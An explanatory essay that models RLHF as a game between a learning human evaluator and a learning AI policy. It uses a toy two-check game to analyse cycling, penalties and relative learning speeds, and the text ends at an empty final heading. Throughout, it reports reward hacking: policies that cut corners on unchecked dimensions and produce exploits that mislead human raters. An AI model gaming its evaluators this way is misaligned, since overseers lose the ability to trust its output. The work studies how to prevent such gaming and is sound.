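# When the human evaluator and the AI policy both learn: convergence, cycles and the advantage of speed

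## What game do a human evaluator and a trained policy play?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after the model has learned to continue text from the web. People rate the model's answers, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rated well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the present form of RLHF.

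When a model is trained on human ratings, the raters also learn, and the companies that employ them can change their instructions. Descriptions of this training usually treat the raters as fixed. If the model changes to get better ratings while the raters change how they rate, the result depends on both. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Here, the *evaluator* is the person or group whose ratings steer the training, and the *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a rule that turns prompts into answers.

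### From ratings to a trained policy

Casper and colleagues describe the training as a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, often two for each prompt, and evaluators mark the better one. People are too slow and too expensive to rate every answer produced in training, so developers fit a *reward model*, which predicts the human rating. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The loop can then start again with answers from the changed policy.

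The usual reward model gives each answer $y$ a single score $r(y)$ and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a preference:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another is preferred in about 73% of comparisons. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, liken the score to a chess player's Elo rating. The policy is then trained to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on few answers unlike the starting model's, so its predictions are least reliable for those answers.

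*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that can each be called reward in this process. True quality is what the developers want, for instance that a program works. The human rating is a particular person's judgment of the answer, usually made in limited time. The training reward is an automatic prediction of that rating, and it is the only one of the three used to update the policy.

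One of their experiments shows how much the three can differ. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. The raters had ten minutes per program, and in a pilot study they wrote about 2.4 simple tests for each. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for this task, so they imitated the raters with a training reward that a program earned by passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the human ratings at 0.59, almost as closely as one human's ratings correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the human ratings less closely, at 0.49.

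An *exploit* is a feature of answers that raises ratings without raising quality. Some exploits work only on the automatic score. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model whose barely readable summaries scored well on a standard word-overlap measure, though any reader would reject them. Other exploits also work on the person, because the reward model has learned the person's weaknesses along with their tastes. Wen and colleagues consider these more harmful, since no reader rejects the answer, and found in their own experiments that ordinary training can produce them. These exploits make the human a player in the game as well as a source of data.

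### Players and payoffs

The evaluator chooses what to check, how long to spend on it, and what to reward. Its payoff is the true quality of the answers the policy ends up giving, minus the time and effort spent checking. The policy chooses a probability for each possible answer to each prompt, and its payoff is the evaluator's rating, as the reward model passes it on.

Game theorists call a game *zero-sum* when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and *general-sum* when the players' interests may partly overlap. Feedback training is general-sum because a correct and clear answer tends to earn the policy a high rating and is also what the evaluator wanted. Their interests diverge when a flaw does not lower the rating, or when the policy is rated highly for something the evaluator does not value on reflection.

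*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) formalises this by adapting Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. An answer has $N$ dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers $K$ of them, with $K$ smaller than $N$. The policy divides a limited amount of effort among all $N$. It gives a dimension that the evaluation misses the weight $(1-\lambda)w_i$, where $w_i$ is the dimension's true importance and $\lambda$ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developers' real aims, drives the policy's behaviour. It gives a covered dimension the weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$, where $r_i$ is the reward for that dimension. The missed dimensions therefore always have the lowest weight relative to their importance, and the policy shifts effort away from them.

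To gauge the size of the effect, suppose two qualities are equally important ($w = 1$), but one is rated at $r = 1$ and the other is unrated, with $\lambda = 1/2$ and benefits that grow with the square root of effort. The ideal is to split effort equally between them. The policy's weights are 1 and 1/2, so its best split is 80% on the rated quality and 20% on the unrated one. Total quality still falls only about 5% short of the ideal, because most of what the policy does for its rating also serves the evaluator.

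Wang and Huang call such distortion inevitable, but their model does not support a claim that strong. The conclusion depends on their assumptions that some part of quality always escapes evaluation and that $\lambda$ is above zero. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the natural reply that a single score can lose a great deal of information and still rank the answers to a particular task correctly. Wang and Huang's model has a more basic limit for the question of two learners, because the evaluation is fixed and only the policy optimises.

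The policy doesn't need to intend any of this. Suppose that one answer in a hundred contains an exploit that always gets the top score. Someone who draws a hundred answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will end up with the exploit about 63% of the time, even though the model that wrote the answers has not changed and has no representation of the scorer. Training on the scores has a more lasting effect, because it makes high-scoring answers more probable next time. Wahi holds that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a policy on its evaluator's mistakes. Wang and Huang, as is usual in economics, require only that an observer could describe the behaviour *as if* the policy were maximising something. In the same way, "the policy gains 3" is shorthand for saying that training will make the behaviour more common.

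### How the human side changes

The evaluator may be one person or a workforce, and a workforce can change how it rates even if nobody in it learns anything.

Most obviously, a rater can get better with practice. Wen and colleagues showed each rater a given question only once, because a second look might improve the rater's judgement of it. A company can also rewrite the guidelines that tell raters what to reward. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no public research had examined how different instructions affect the result. The company can also replace the raters. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI selected evaluators for their agreement with its researchers. Under such a rule, a shift in the researchers' opinions would change the ratings through hiring alone. Finally, the company can give raters tools. Raters in Wen and colleagues' programming study could write test cases and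 run the code, and someone who can run a program will catch different flaws from someone who can only read it.

Evaluators' behaviour can change without improving. Casper and colleagues point out that many evaluators are paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners, and that it was becoming common for knowledge workers to pass their tasks to chatbots. "Adaptation" here includes this sort of drift, and a player's *adaptation rate* is how much it changes its behaviour per unit of time in response to the other. Casper and colleagues discuss selection and instruction as general design choices rather than responses to a new exploit, so their survey shows which moves the human side has but doesn't establish how often people make them because of something the policy did.

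The policy faces a different kind of problem if the human evaluator also changes. Suppose raters favour long answers. If their preference stays the same, the policy's answers grow until extra length no longer raises their ratings, and then the policy settles. This is ordinary optimisation against a fixed target. If instead the raters tire of padding and start to mark it down, the answers that training has just made common score worse, and the policy has to change again. Wahi makes the same distinction between adaptation to a fixed evaluator and what he calls co-adaptation, and warns that a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

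Adaptation is two-sided here only if the human evaluators change too, so retraining the reward model is not enough. Developers often collect new ratings on the policy's latest answers and update the reward model with them, but if the same people apply the same standards as before, only the prediction of their ratings has changed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) names co-adaptation of evaluator and policy as one of three forces behind reward hacking, the pursuit of high scores at the expense of the intended goal. It proposes that this mutual adjustment often stabilises blind spots instead of removing them. But its "evaluator" may be a person, a learned reward model or a set of unit tests, which blurs the distinction between people changing and a reward model being retrained. The hypothesis therefore cannot settle much about human raters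 in particular.

### Where existing game models put the human

Researchers have described feedback training as a game several times, with different players. Understanding these models requires a few terms. A *best response* is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player is doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. A *mixed strategy* is a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities, as when a goalkeeper dives left on some penalties and right on others.

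Munos and colleagues use all three. In their Nash learning from human feedback, two policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers its answer. They want a policy that no rival beats on average, which is a Nash equilibrium. This approach is useful when preferences are cyclic. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Giving each answer a single score can't represent these preferences. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy that gives each answer a third of the time, and no rival beats it more than half the time.

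The circle in this example comes from a fixed table of human preferences. Nobody in the population changes their mind, so it differs from the cycling that two learners could produce, although the two may look alike. Human preferences only set the rules of the game. The later paper *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the learning algorithm more stable but still takes those preferences as given.

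Other models have the players move in order. In a *Stackelberg game*, a *leader* commits to a strategy first, and a *follower* sees it and plays a best response. The leader can choose its strategy with that response in mind. The choice of leader is partly up to the modeller. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which treats a different learning problem, builds one algorithm for each order of play and notes that, to solve such a game, the follower should learn very quickly and the leader slowly.

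*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives both roles to policies. The leader writes an answer, and the follower reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. The table of human preferences again stays fixed. A mixed strategy is useful because it hides a player's move, but here the follower sees the actual answer, so the leader gains nothing by randomising.

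Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, come closer to the present question. They model the policy as the leader and the reward model, which developers retrain on the policy's outputs, as the follower. Some earlier models they review reverse this order. Each answer affects the policy's payoff in two ways, because it receives a score now and enters the data that will shape later scores. Standard training counts only the immediate score. They argue that a policy trained this way keeps moving into regions where the reward model overestimates quality, and that by the time retraining has corrected one region, the policy has moved to another. They call this alignment collapse. Their remedy adds the effect on later scores to the policy's objective, which reduces the incentive to produce overrated answers even before retraining corrects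 their scores.

The evidence is suggestive but small in scale. With a one-billion-parameter language model, the corrected training beat standard training in 63% of decided comparisons when the correction used the true utilities, and in 55% when it estimated them. In a simpler simulation, collapse largely disappeared once the reward model was big enough, and keeping all the old training data also helped a good deal, so collapse is not inevitable.

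More important here, a frozen language model stood in for the human evaluator, as "a stationary proxy for human preference". The remedy relies on this proxy. Retraining lowers an overrated answer's score because the proxy's new labels reflect the answer's true worth, whereas a person fooled by the answer would supply a label that confirms the error.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) does treat people as players. Several raters with different tastes each want the final policy to suit them, and each may misreport. The paper shows that a single strategic rater can almost completely ruin the outcome of an existing method. It also shows that, with $k$ raters, any method that always makes honesty the best strategy delivers at most $1/k$ of the achievable benefit in the worst case. But the raters play against one another, and the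 policy is only what the algorithm returns at the end. The raters' tastes never change, and the data arrive in one batch.

In some very recent work both sides learn, but neither is a person. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) alternates between training a policy and training a model that writes the criteria for judging it. The evaluator model improved more when it trained on the current policy's answers, and training on an old policy's answers could make it worse. If people resemble such models in this respect, that is a reason to expect a human evaluator who stops learning to become worse at judging a policy that keeps changing. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), one network plays both roles in turn, while a smaller frozen model does the judging. The models discussed in this section therefore include a learning policy with fixed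 human preferences, human raters without a learning opponent, or two learning machines, but none pairs a person who learns with a policy that learns.

### The two-check game

A very small game is enough to study that pairing. A policy answers questions that call for both an argument and sources. To save effort, it leaves a flaw in either the reasoning or the citations of each answer. The evaluator only has time to check one of the two. Checking the flawed part always reveals the flaw, and the evaluator then loses nothing. The evaluator loses 3 points for missing a flaw in the reasoning, since the conclusion may be wrong, and 1 point for missing a flaw in the citations. The policy gains whatever the evaluator loses.

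| | Evaluator checks reasoning | Evaluator checks citations |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy cuts reasoning** | 0 | 3 |
| **Policy cuts citations** | 1 | 0 |

Each number is the evaluator's loss and the policy's gain. The evaluator has to pick a check before knowing whether the policy has skimped on the reasoning or the citations, so for any single answer the two effectively choose at the same time, unlike Pásztor and colleagues' leader and follower. Either side can also mix, which means choosing at random. If the evaluator picks each check by tossing a fair coin, half the flaws get through, and the average loss per answer is 1.5 when the policy always skimps on the reasoning and 0.5 when it always skimps on the citations.

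Over many answers, the evaluator and the policy can each respond to what the other has done. An evaluator who keeps finding bad citations may check citations more often, and training will make the policy's unpunished flaws more frequent. The set-up resembles Wang and Huang's, where quality has two dimensions and the evaluator can assess only one, except that here the evaluator chooses which one to assess and can change that choice.

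The game is harsher than real training in that it is zero-sum and gives the policy no honest answer that would please both sides. It covers only the part of feedback training where the evaluator's and the policy's interests conflict, so its numbers cannot measure how much a real evaluator gains from the whole process.

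## Does learning on both sides settle down or go round in circles?

The two-check game has one Nash equilibrium, and in it both sides mix. Let $p$ be the chance that the evaluator checks the reasoning and $q$ the chance that the policy cuts it. A flaw in the reasoning gets past the evaluator with probability $q(1-p)$, and a flaw in the citations with probability $(1-q)p$. With the losses from the table, the expected loss per answer is

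$$L = 3q(1-p) + (1-q)p = 3q + p - 4pq.$$

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the policy always cut the reasoning, the evaluator would always check it, and the policy would then do better by cutting the citations. At equilibrium, each side must therefore be indifferent between its two actions. Let $p$ be the probability that the evaluator checks the reasoning and $q$ the probability that the policy cuts it. The policy gains $3(1-p)$ on average by cutting the reasoning and $p$ by cutting the citations, which are equal at $p = 3/4$. The evaluator loses $1-q$ on average by checking the reasoning and $3q$ by checking the citations, which are equal at $q = 1/4$. The evaluator's average loss is then 0.75 points per answer.

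A person with the payoff table could work out the equilibrium in a minute, but training involves no such calculation and raters seldom do one. Each side adjusts to what it has recently encountered, and in this game that kind of adjustment does not lead to the equilibrium.

### Learning by small steps

Write $x = p - 3/4$ and $y = q - 1/4$ for the two sides' distances from equilibrium. The loss becomes $L = 0.75 - 4xy$. Now suppose that each side keeps shifting its probability in whichever direction helps it at that moment, the evaluator at adaptation rate $a$ and the policy at rate $b$. In continuous time,

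$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 4ay, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -4bx.$$

Suppose the evaluator starts out checking the reasoning too often. The policy then does better by cutting the citations, so it cuts the reasoning less. While $q$ is below 25%, the evaluator does better by checking the citations, so it keeps shifting towards them even after $p$ drops below 75%. The reasoning now gets too few checks, so the policy cuts it more and more. The evaluator then goes back to checking it, and both end up where they began.

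The quantity $x^2/a + y^2/b$ stays constant (its rate of change is $8xy - 8xy = 0$), so the pair $(p, q)$ travels round a closed ellipse and never settles at the centre. If the policy adapts 100 times as fast as the evaluator, its swings are 10 times as wide as the evaluator's. On the widest loop that keeps $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 100%, $q$ ranges from 0 to 50% while $p$ moves only between 72.5% and 77.5%. The average loss over a full loop is still 0.75, because $xy$ averages to zero.

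*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) proves a general version for two players with two actions each. Play either converges to a Nash equilibrium or keeps moving while the average payoffs approach those of an equilibrium. If a loop would push a probability below 0 or above 1, play moves along that boundary until it joins a loop that stays within the range. The paper also identifies games without loops. For example, when both players want to match each other's choice, each settles on a single action. The two-check game loops because the evaluator shifts its checks toward the policy's cuts, while the policy shifts its cuts away from the checks.

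Actual learning comes in steps, and a step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside the circle. If both sides update at the same time with step size 0.025, each step multiplies their distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or by about 1.64 over 100 steps. One lap takes about 63 steps, so a pair that starts 0.1 away from equilibrium reaches the edge of the possible range after roughly three laps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. At half the step size, 200 steps go as far around the loop as 100 full-size steps and widen it by a factor of 1.28.

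The loop widens because both sides update at once. If the policy instead responds to the evaluator's newest probability rather than the previous one, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 + 4\eta xy$, with $\eta$ the step size, stays constant, and the loop neither widens nor shrinks. Feedback training in rounds, where people rate a finished batch before the policy changes, is closer to this alternating case. The outward spiral may therefore matter less in practice than the circling, which continues even when the two sides take turns.

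### How general the circling is

The circling does not depend on the particular learning rule. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of rules called "follow the regularised leader". (The "leader" is the action that would have earned the most so far, not the leader in a Stackelberg game.) Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, then plays the mixed strategy that maximises the expected total minus a smoothing term. The smoothing term discourages putting all the probability on one action.

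They proved that in a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path of play comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The result holds in continuous time, even if the players use different smoothing terms. The proof tracks differences in accumulated payoff. In these terms, a set of starting points keeps its volume as play goes on, so it can't shrink to a single resting point. A conserved quantity, which plays the same role as $x^2/a + y^2/b$ above, keeps these differences bounded. A theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 for the motion of three bodies under gravity then implies that play keeps returning close to where it started.

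Actions that are not part of any equilibrium die out, and play cycles among the rest. These learning rules converge only when the game has a single equilibrium and it consists of pure actions. That would be the case if the policy had one shortcut that was worth taking whatever the evaluator checked.

With discrete steps, the behaviour is again generally worse. The *multiplicative weights* rule multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the action's current payoff and $\eta$ is the step size, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that two players who use this rule move away from a fully mixed equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some action has almost no probability. This holds even if their step sizes differ or shrink over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative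 Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, contrasted this with the continuous version, which keeps returning close to earlier states. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), players who learn from randomly sampled actions also end up at the boundary.

Play does not settle there. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier findings in which it "fluctuates bizarrely near the boundary". The two-check game helps explain why. Suppose the policy has almost stopped cutting the reasoning, with $q$ at one in a thousand, and the evaluator now checks only citations. Cutting the reasoning scores 3 points more than the alternative, but at step size 0.025 the odds of that cut grow by only 7.8% per step, so they take about 92 steps to reach even. For most of that time the evaluator sees hardly any sign of the flaw, which then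 quickly becomes common.

### The average settles, but users get the last policy

The same learning rules do converge to equilibrium in one sense, as textbooks often say. A player's *regret* is the gap between its average result and the average it would have got by always playing the best single action. Under the continuous rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied, regret falls at least as fast as a constant divided by time, whatever the opponent does.

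In a zero-sum game, low regret on both sides keeps the average loss and the average strategies close to equilibrium. Suppose both sides of the two-check game have regret of at most $\varepsilon$. Against the policy's average behaviour, the better of the two checks never loses more than 0.75, so the evaluator's average loss is at most $0.75 + \varepsilon$. By the same argument for the policy, that loss is at least $0.75 - \varepsilon$. The average strategies therefore form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. The actual strategies can still go round in circles for ever, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that analysing regret alone is not enough to distinguish this from settling down.

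Users, however, never interact with the average policy. To release it, a developer would have to keep every intermediate policy and pick one at random for each answer. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), which presents an algorithm for training language models on preferences, rejects this because of "prohibitively high storage and inference costs". Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) note in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that deep neural networks are inherently hard to average over time. Averaging the weights of two networks, for example, does not in general produce a network that behaves like the average of the two.

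So it matters when training stops. On the widest loop with equal adaptation rates, the chance $q$ that the released policy cuts the reasoning could be anything from 0 to 50%. A user who checks nothing loses $1 + 2q$ points per answer, which is between 1 and 2 points depending on the stopping time, compared with 1.5 at equilibrium. An average over all of training would look healthy in either case.

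### What makes play settle

Developers already use one remedy for another reason: the penalty in RLHF for drifting from the starting model also damps cycles.

To see how, subtract $\frac{c}{2}(q-q_0)^2$ from the policy's payoff in the two-check game, where $q_0$ is how often the starting model cuts the reasoning and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. (RLHF uses a different formula for the distance, but a squared difference keeps the algebra short.) The policy's equation becomes

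$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -b\,\big(4x + c\,(q-q_0)\big).$$

The new penalty term acts like friction. With $c = 1$ and both rates equal to 1, each lap is less than half as wide as the one before. With simultaneous steps of 0.025, the penalty reverses the outward spiral only if its strength $c$ is above 0.4. At $c = 1$, the distance from the resting point roughly halves in 100 steps, whereas it grew by 64% without the penalty.

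In this game, the penalty also moves the resting point by changing how often the evaluator checks the reasoning. The evaluator has no penalty and stops adjusting only when it is indifferent, so $q$ still has to be 25%. If the starting model cut the reasoning half the time, the penalty pulls the policy back towards that rate. The evaluator then has to check the reasoning in about 81% of cases, up from 75%, to keep $q$ at 25%. The loss stays at 0.75. A much stronger penalty (above $c = 4$) would change the loss too, because the policy could no longer move far enough from the starting model to make the evaluator indifferent.

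Perolat and colleagues prove a more general version in which both players are penalised. Each time a player takes an action, it transfers $\eta \log(\pi/\mu)$ points to its opponent, where $\pi$ is the probability of that action under the player's current strategy, $\mu$ is its probability under a reference strategy, and $\eta$ is now the strength of the penalty. A player therefore loses points when it takes an action that it favours more than the reference does, and its opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. Play then converges to the equilibrium of the altered game. The smoothing term in "follow the regularised leader" is also called regularisation, but it does not have this effect. It changes only how a player responds to past payoffs, not the payoffs themselves.

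Perolat and colleagues recover the original equilibrium in stages. They let play settle, make the resulting strategies the new reference, and repeat. In the two-check game, replacing the reference once is enough. When the new reference cuts the reasoning 25% of the time, the penalty is zero at the resting point, and the evaluator can go back to 75%. But the reference has to stay fixed long enough for play to settle. If a developer replaced it after every step, each update would maximise the current payoff minus a penalty for leaving the previous policy. With the usual logarithmic penalty, this is the multiplicative weights rule, which spirals outwards.

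A penalty can come from the rater as well as from a developer. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves convergence in a class of zero-sum games for players who keep some positive rate of exploration, meaning that they go on trying actions that currently look worse. A rater can add a similar penalty by making a share of checks at random, regardless of which flaws have appeared recently.

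Other remedies change how the players update while keeping the payoffs the same. In an *extragradient* method, both players compute a trial step, then use the situation that would result to choose their actual step. In the two-check game, with the same step size of 0.025, this shrinks the distance from equilibrium to 61% of its starting value in 100 steps. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) studies a variant of multiplicative weights that needs less computation, in which players extrapolate from the last two rounds. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) combines a look-ahead step with a penalty and proves that the last policy converges at an exponential rate in the kind of game Munos and colleagues proposed. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* has a similar guarantee. In both, the two players are policies and the human preferences are fixed, so neither result covers an evaluator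 who learns. If only the policy looks one step ahead, the players in the two-check game keep circling the equilibrium, just as they do when they take turns.

### Very different speeds

Play seems likely to settle if one side learns much faster than the other, because the fast side would finish adapting before the slow side moved, leaving the slow side with something close to an ordinary optimisation problem. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020) turned this idea into a learning rule in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*. The leader moves slowly and accounts for how the follower's best response will shift, while the follower improves its own payoff at a faster rate. In zero-sum games the rule can converge only to Stackelberg equilibria, and it does converge if it starts close enough to a suitable one. For noisy updates, their longer paper *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg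 Games* (2019) requires the leader's step size to shrink towards zero relative to the follower's.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, removed the leader's anticipation of the follower's response and kept only the difference in learning speed. They showed that when the follower learns faster than the leader by a large enough finite ratio, play is stable near a point if and only if the follower is at a strict best response there and the leader is at a strict optimum, taking into account how the follower would respond.

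The "strict" condition in these theorems means that the follower's payoff must be curved, so that any move away from its best response makes it worse off. In the two-check game, the policy's payoff is a straight line in $q$ for any given $p$. At equilibrium that line is flat, so every $q$ is equally good. Fiez and colleagues name the game $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ as an exception to their conditions, and $0.75 - 4xy$ has the same form. A hundredfold difference in speed therefore stretches the circle into a long ellipse but does not make the two sides converge.

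A penalty supplies the missing curvature, and speed then helps. With $c = 1$, play in the two-check game stops circling once the policy is more than 64 times as fast as the evaluator, and at a ratio of 100 it settles without completing a lap. If the evaluator is instead 100 times as fast and the penalty still falls only on the policy, play keeps circling, and each lap is only about 8% narrower than the last when the policy's rate is 1. So it matters whether the penalty falls on the faster player. Fiez and Ratliff found a related interaction when they trained image generators against networks that try to spot fakes. They had to tune the difference in speed and the strength of regularisation together.

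### People and language models

People may not learn in small steps. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had 20 people play a simple continuous game against a machine that followed its gradient, and the people's choices fitted a best response better than a gradual climb. Best responses would help convergence. Suppose the evaluator in the two-check game instantly switches to whichever check is better. When $q$ is above 25%, the evaluator checks only the reasoning, which drives $q$ down. When $q$ is below 25%, it checks only citations, which lets $q$ rise. The policy stays close to its equilibrium, and the evaluator averages three reasoning checks in four. Perolat and colleagues mention earlier proofs that a learner's actual strategy can converge when its opponent plays a best response.

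But a best response requires knowing what the policy is doing now, and ratings take time to collect and interpret. Suppose this evaluator reacts ten steps late and the policy's step size is still 0.025. While the evaluator checks only citations, $q$ rises by 0.075 per step and reaches 100% before the evaluator reacts. While the evaluator checks only the reasoning, $q$ falls by 0.025 per step until it reaches zero. An evaluator who switches completely but acts on old information therefore produces larger cycles than one who adjusts in small steps.

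The evaluator may also not see enough to respond correctly. Singh and colleagues assume that each player can observe the other's probabilities. In the two-check game, an evaluator who finds the citations sound can infer that the reasoning is flawed, because every answer has exactly one flaw. A real rater who checks the citations and finds nothing wrong learns nothing about the reasoning, and may well conclude that the answer is good. The equations above then have the wrong term for the human side, and we can predict little from the mathematics of cycles.

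Most of the convergence proofs treat a policy as a table with a separate, freely adjustable probability for each answer. *Extragradient Preference Optimization* lists this among its limitations. In a neural network, fixing a flaw in one kind of answer also changes other kinds. The guarantees for players of different speeds allow for complicated payoffs, but they only apply near a suitable resting point, and training may never get near one.

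The game itself may also change. New abilities give the policy new ways to cut corners, and new tools give the evaluator new checks. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) studies zero-sum games whose payoffs evolve along with the players and again finds that a weighted distance from equilibrium stays constant, so a changing game does not by itself stop the circling. But this result requires the payoffs to change in a particular, regular way, and nobody has shown that the discovery of exploits changes them in that way.

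The recurrence theorem guarantees a return after some finite time, but that time may be far longer than any training run. If a company revises its rating guidelines only a few times over the life of a model, the two sides may complete only part of a cycle. An observer would then see a drift in one direction, which would be hard to tell from steady progress or steady decline.

The most important assumption is probably that the game is zero-sum. Suppose the policy in the two-check game can also give an answer with no flaw, which causes the evaluator no loss and earns the policy a rating worth 0.8 points. If the evaluator checks the reasoning with probability $p$, cutting the reasoning earns $3(1-p)$ and cutting the citations earns $p$, so the sound answer earns the most when $p$ is between 73.3% and 80%. Training then removes both cuts, the evaluator has no flaws left to react to, and play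 can settle there. If the sound answer earns only 0.7, one of the two cuts always earns more, whatever the evaluator does, and the cycling continues. The threshold is 0.75, which is what the policy could earn at equilibrium by cutting corners.

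## Is it an advantage to learn faster than the other side?

When both sides move continuously in the two-check game, a hundredfold difference in speed stretches the cycle but leaves the evaluator's average loss at 0.75 points. If the faster side instead has time to finish adapting before the slower side moves again, they are playing a Stackelberg game in which the slower side leads and the faster side follows. Speed is then an advantage only if it is better to follow than to lead.

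### The slower side leads

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied a decision-maker who uses a statistical model to classify people while those people change their behaviour to get a better result. Loan applicants, for example, may sign up for extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier research treated the decision-maker as the leader and assumed that everyone else responded to a new model immediately. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time and argued that which side leads depends on how often each one updates.

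Their model divides time into epochs. The slower side moves once at the start of each epoch, and the faster side then makes $\tau$ updates. If $\tau$ is large, the faster side has practically reached its best response by the end of the epoch. The slower side's payoff therefore depends on how its choice performs after the faster side has responded.

Spam filtering is their running example. If a company leaves its filter in place for many months, spammers do best to write emails that get past that filter. If the company instead retrains the filter every couple of hours, while the spammers change their emails once a week, an email that gets past the current filter is worth little, because the number of people who click on it during the week will depend on the retrained filter. The company has become the follower by speeding up, and the spammers now need an email that will still do well after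 the filter has reacted to it.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that learning can lead to the equilibrium of either order of play, with the decision-maker moving first or people moving first. A slow decision-maker can try slightly different models, wait for people to adapt to each one, and move towards the models that give lower losses. Its average loss then approaches what an ideal leader would get. The proof requires that people's regret vanishes within each epoch, and that the decision-maker's loss, measured after people have responded, is a convex function of the model (shaped like a bowl, with no false minimum). The bound on the excess loss shrinks only in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ epochs, so halving it takes sixteen times as many epochs. Learning would be very slow if every epoch needed a new round of human ratings.

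When the decision-maker is fast enough to reach its best response within each epoch, and the people learn from the losses they suffer after it has reacted, the average losses of both sides approach the equilibrium in which the people lead. Both results assume that every best response is unique. The two-check game breaks this assumption at its equilibrium, where the policy does equally well with either of its two cuts.

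In the main theorems, the number of fast updates per epoch grows without limit, but Zrnic and colleagues also give a case where a fixed number is enough. This case requires the people to improve by gradient descent on a sufficiently curved objective and to start each epoch where they left off. If they started each epoch from an arbitrary point instead, the decision-maker's errors would keep adding up. In feedback training, a developer who keeps training the latest policy is closer to the favourable case than one who returns to the original model each round.

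In feedback training, the evaluator corresponds to the decision-maker, and the policy corresponds to the people who want a good result. Training typically updates the policy many times between rounds of human ratings, so the human is the slower side and leads.

### When both sides would rather the judge followed

Leading may be the worse position even when interests partly overlap. Zrnic and colleagues show this first for linear regression, and a small example illustrates why. A decision-maker predicts an outcome from one feature, which has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1. Applicants can inflate the feature by up to 2 units. If the decision-maker leads, applicants inflate it by the full 2 units for any positive weight, so the decision-maker does best by cutting the weight to 1/5. The applicants then gain 2/5 of a point on their predicted outcome. The decision-maker's loss,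 which is half the squared error, is 0.4 above the level due to unavoidable noise.

If the applicants lead, they have to consider that the decision-maker will trust the feature less the more they inflate it. They gain the most by inflating it by 1 unit, and the decision-maker then gives it a weight of 1/2. The applicants gain 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the decision-maker's loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

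The same preference appears in logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to one of two classes. In this setting, only people in the negative class can shift their features to look positive. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when these people lead. In their simulations of 50,000 epochs with 200 fast updates each, both sides did clearly better with the people leading when the limit on manipulation was 2 and either 10% or 50% of the population was truly positive. With a limit of 1, or with 90% positive, the order made no difference in the long run.

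Something similar could happen when raters turn against padded answers, because they may also give less credit to long answers that deserve it. But a faster evaluator would not be enough to get the better outcome. The policy would also have to hold back in anticipation of the evaluator's reaction, and standard training does not encourage this because it counts only the immediate score.

### What leading costs under pure conflict

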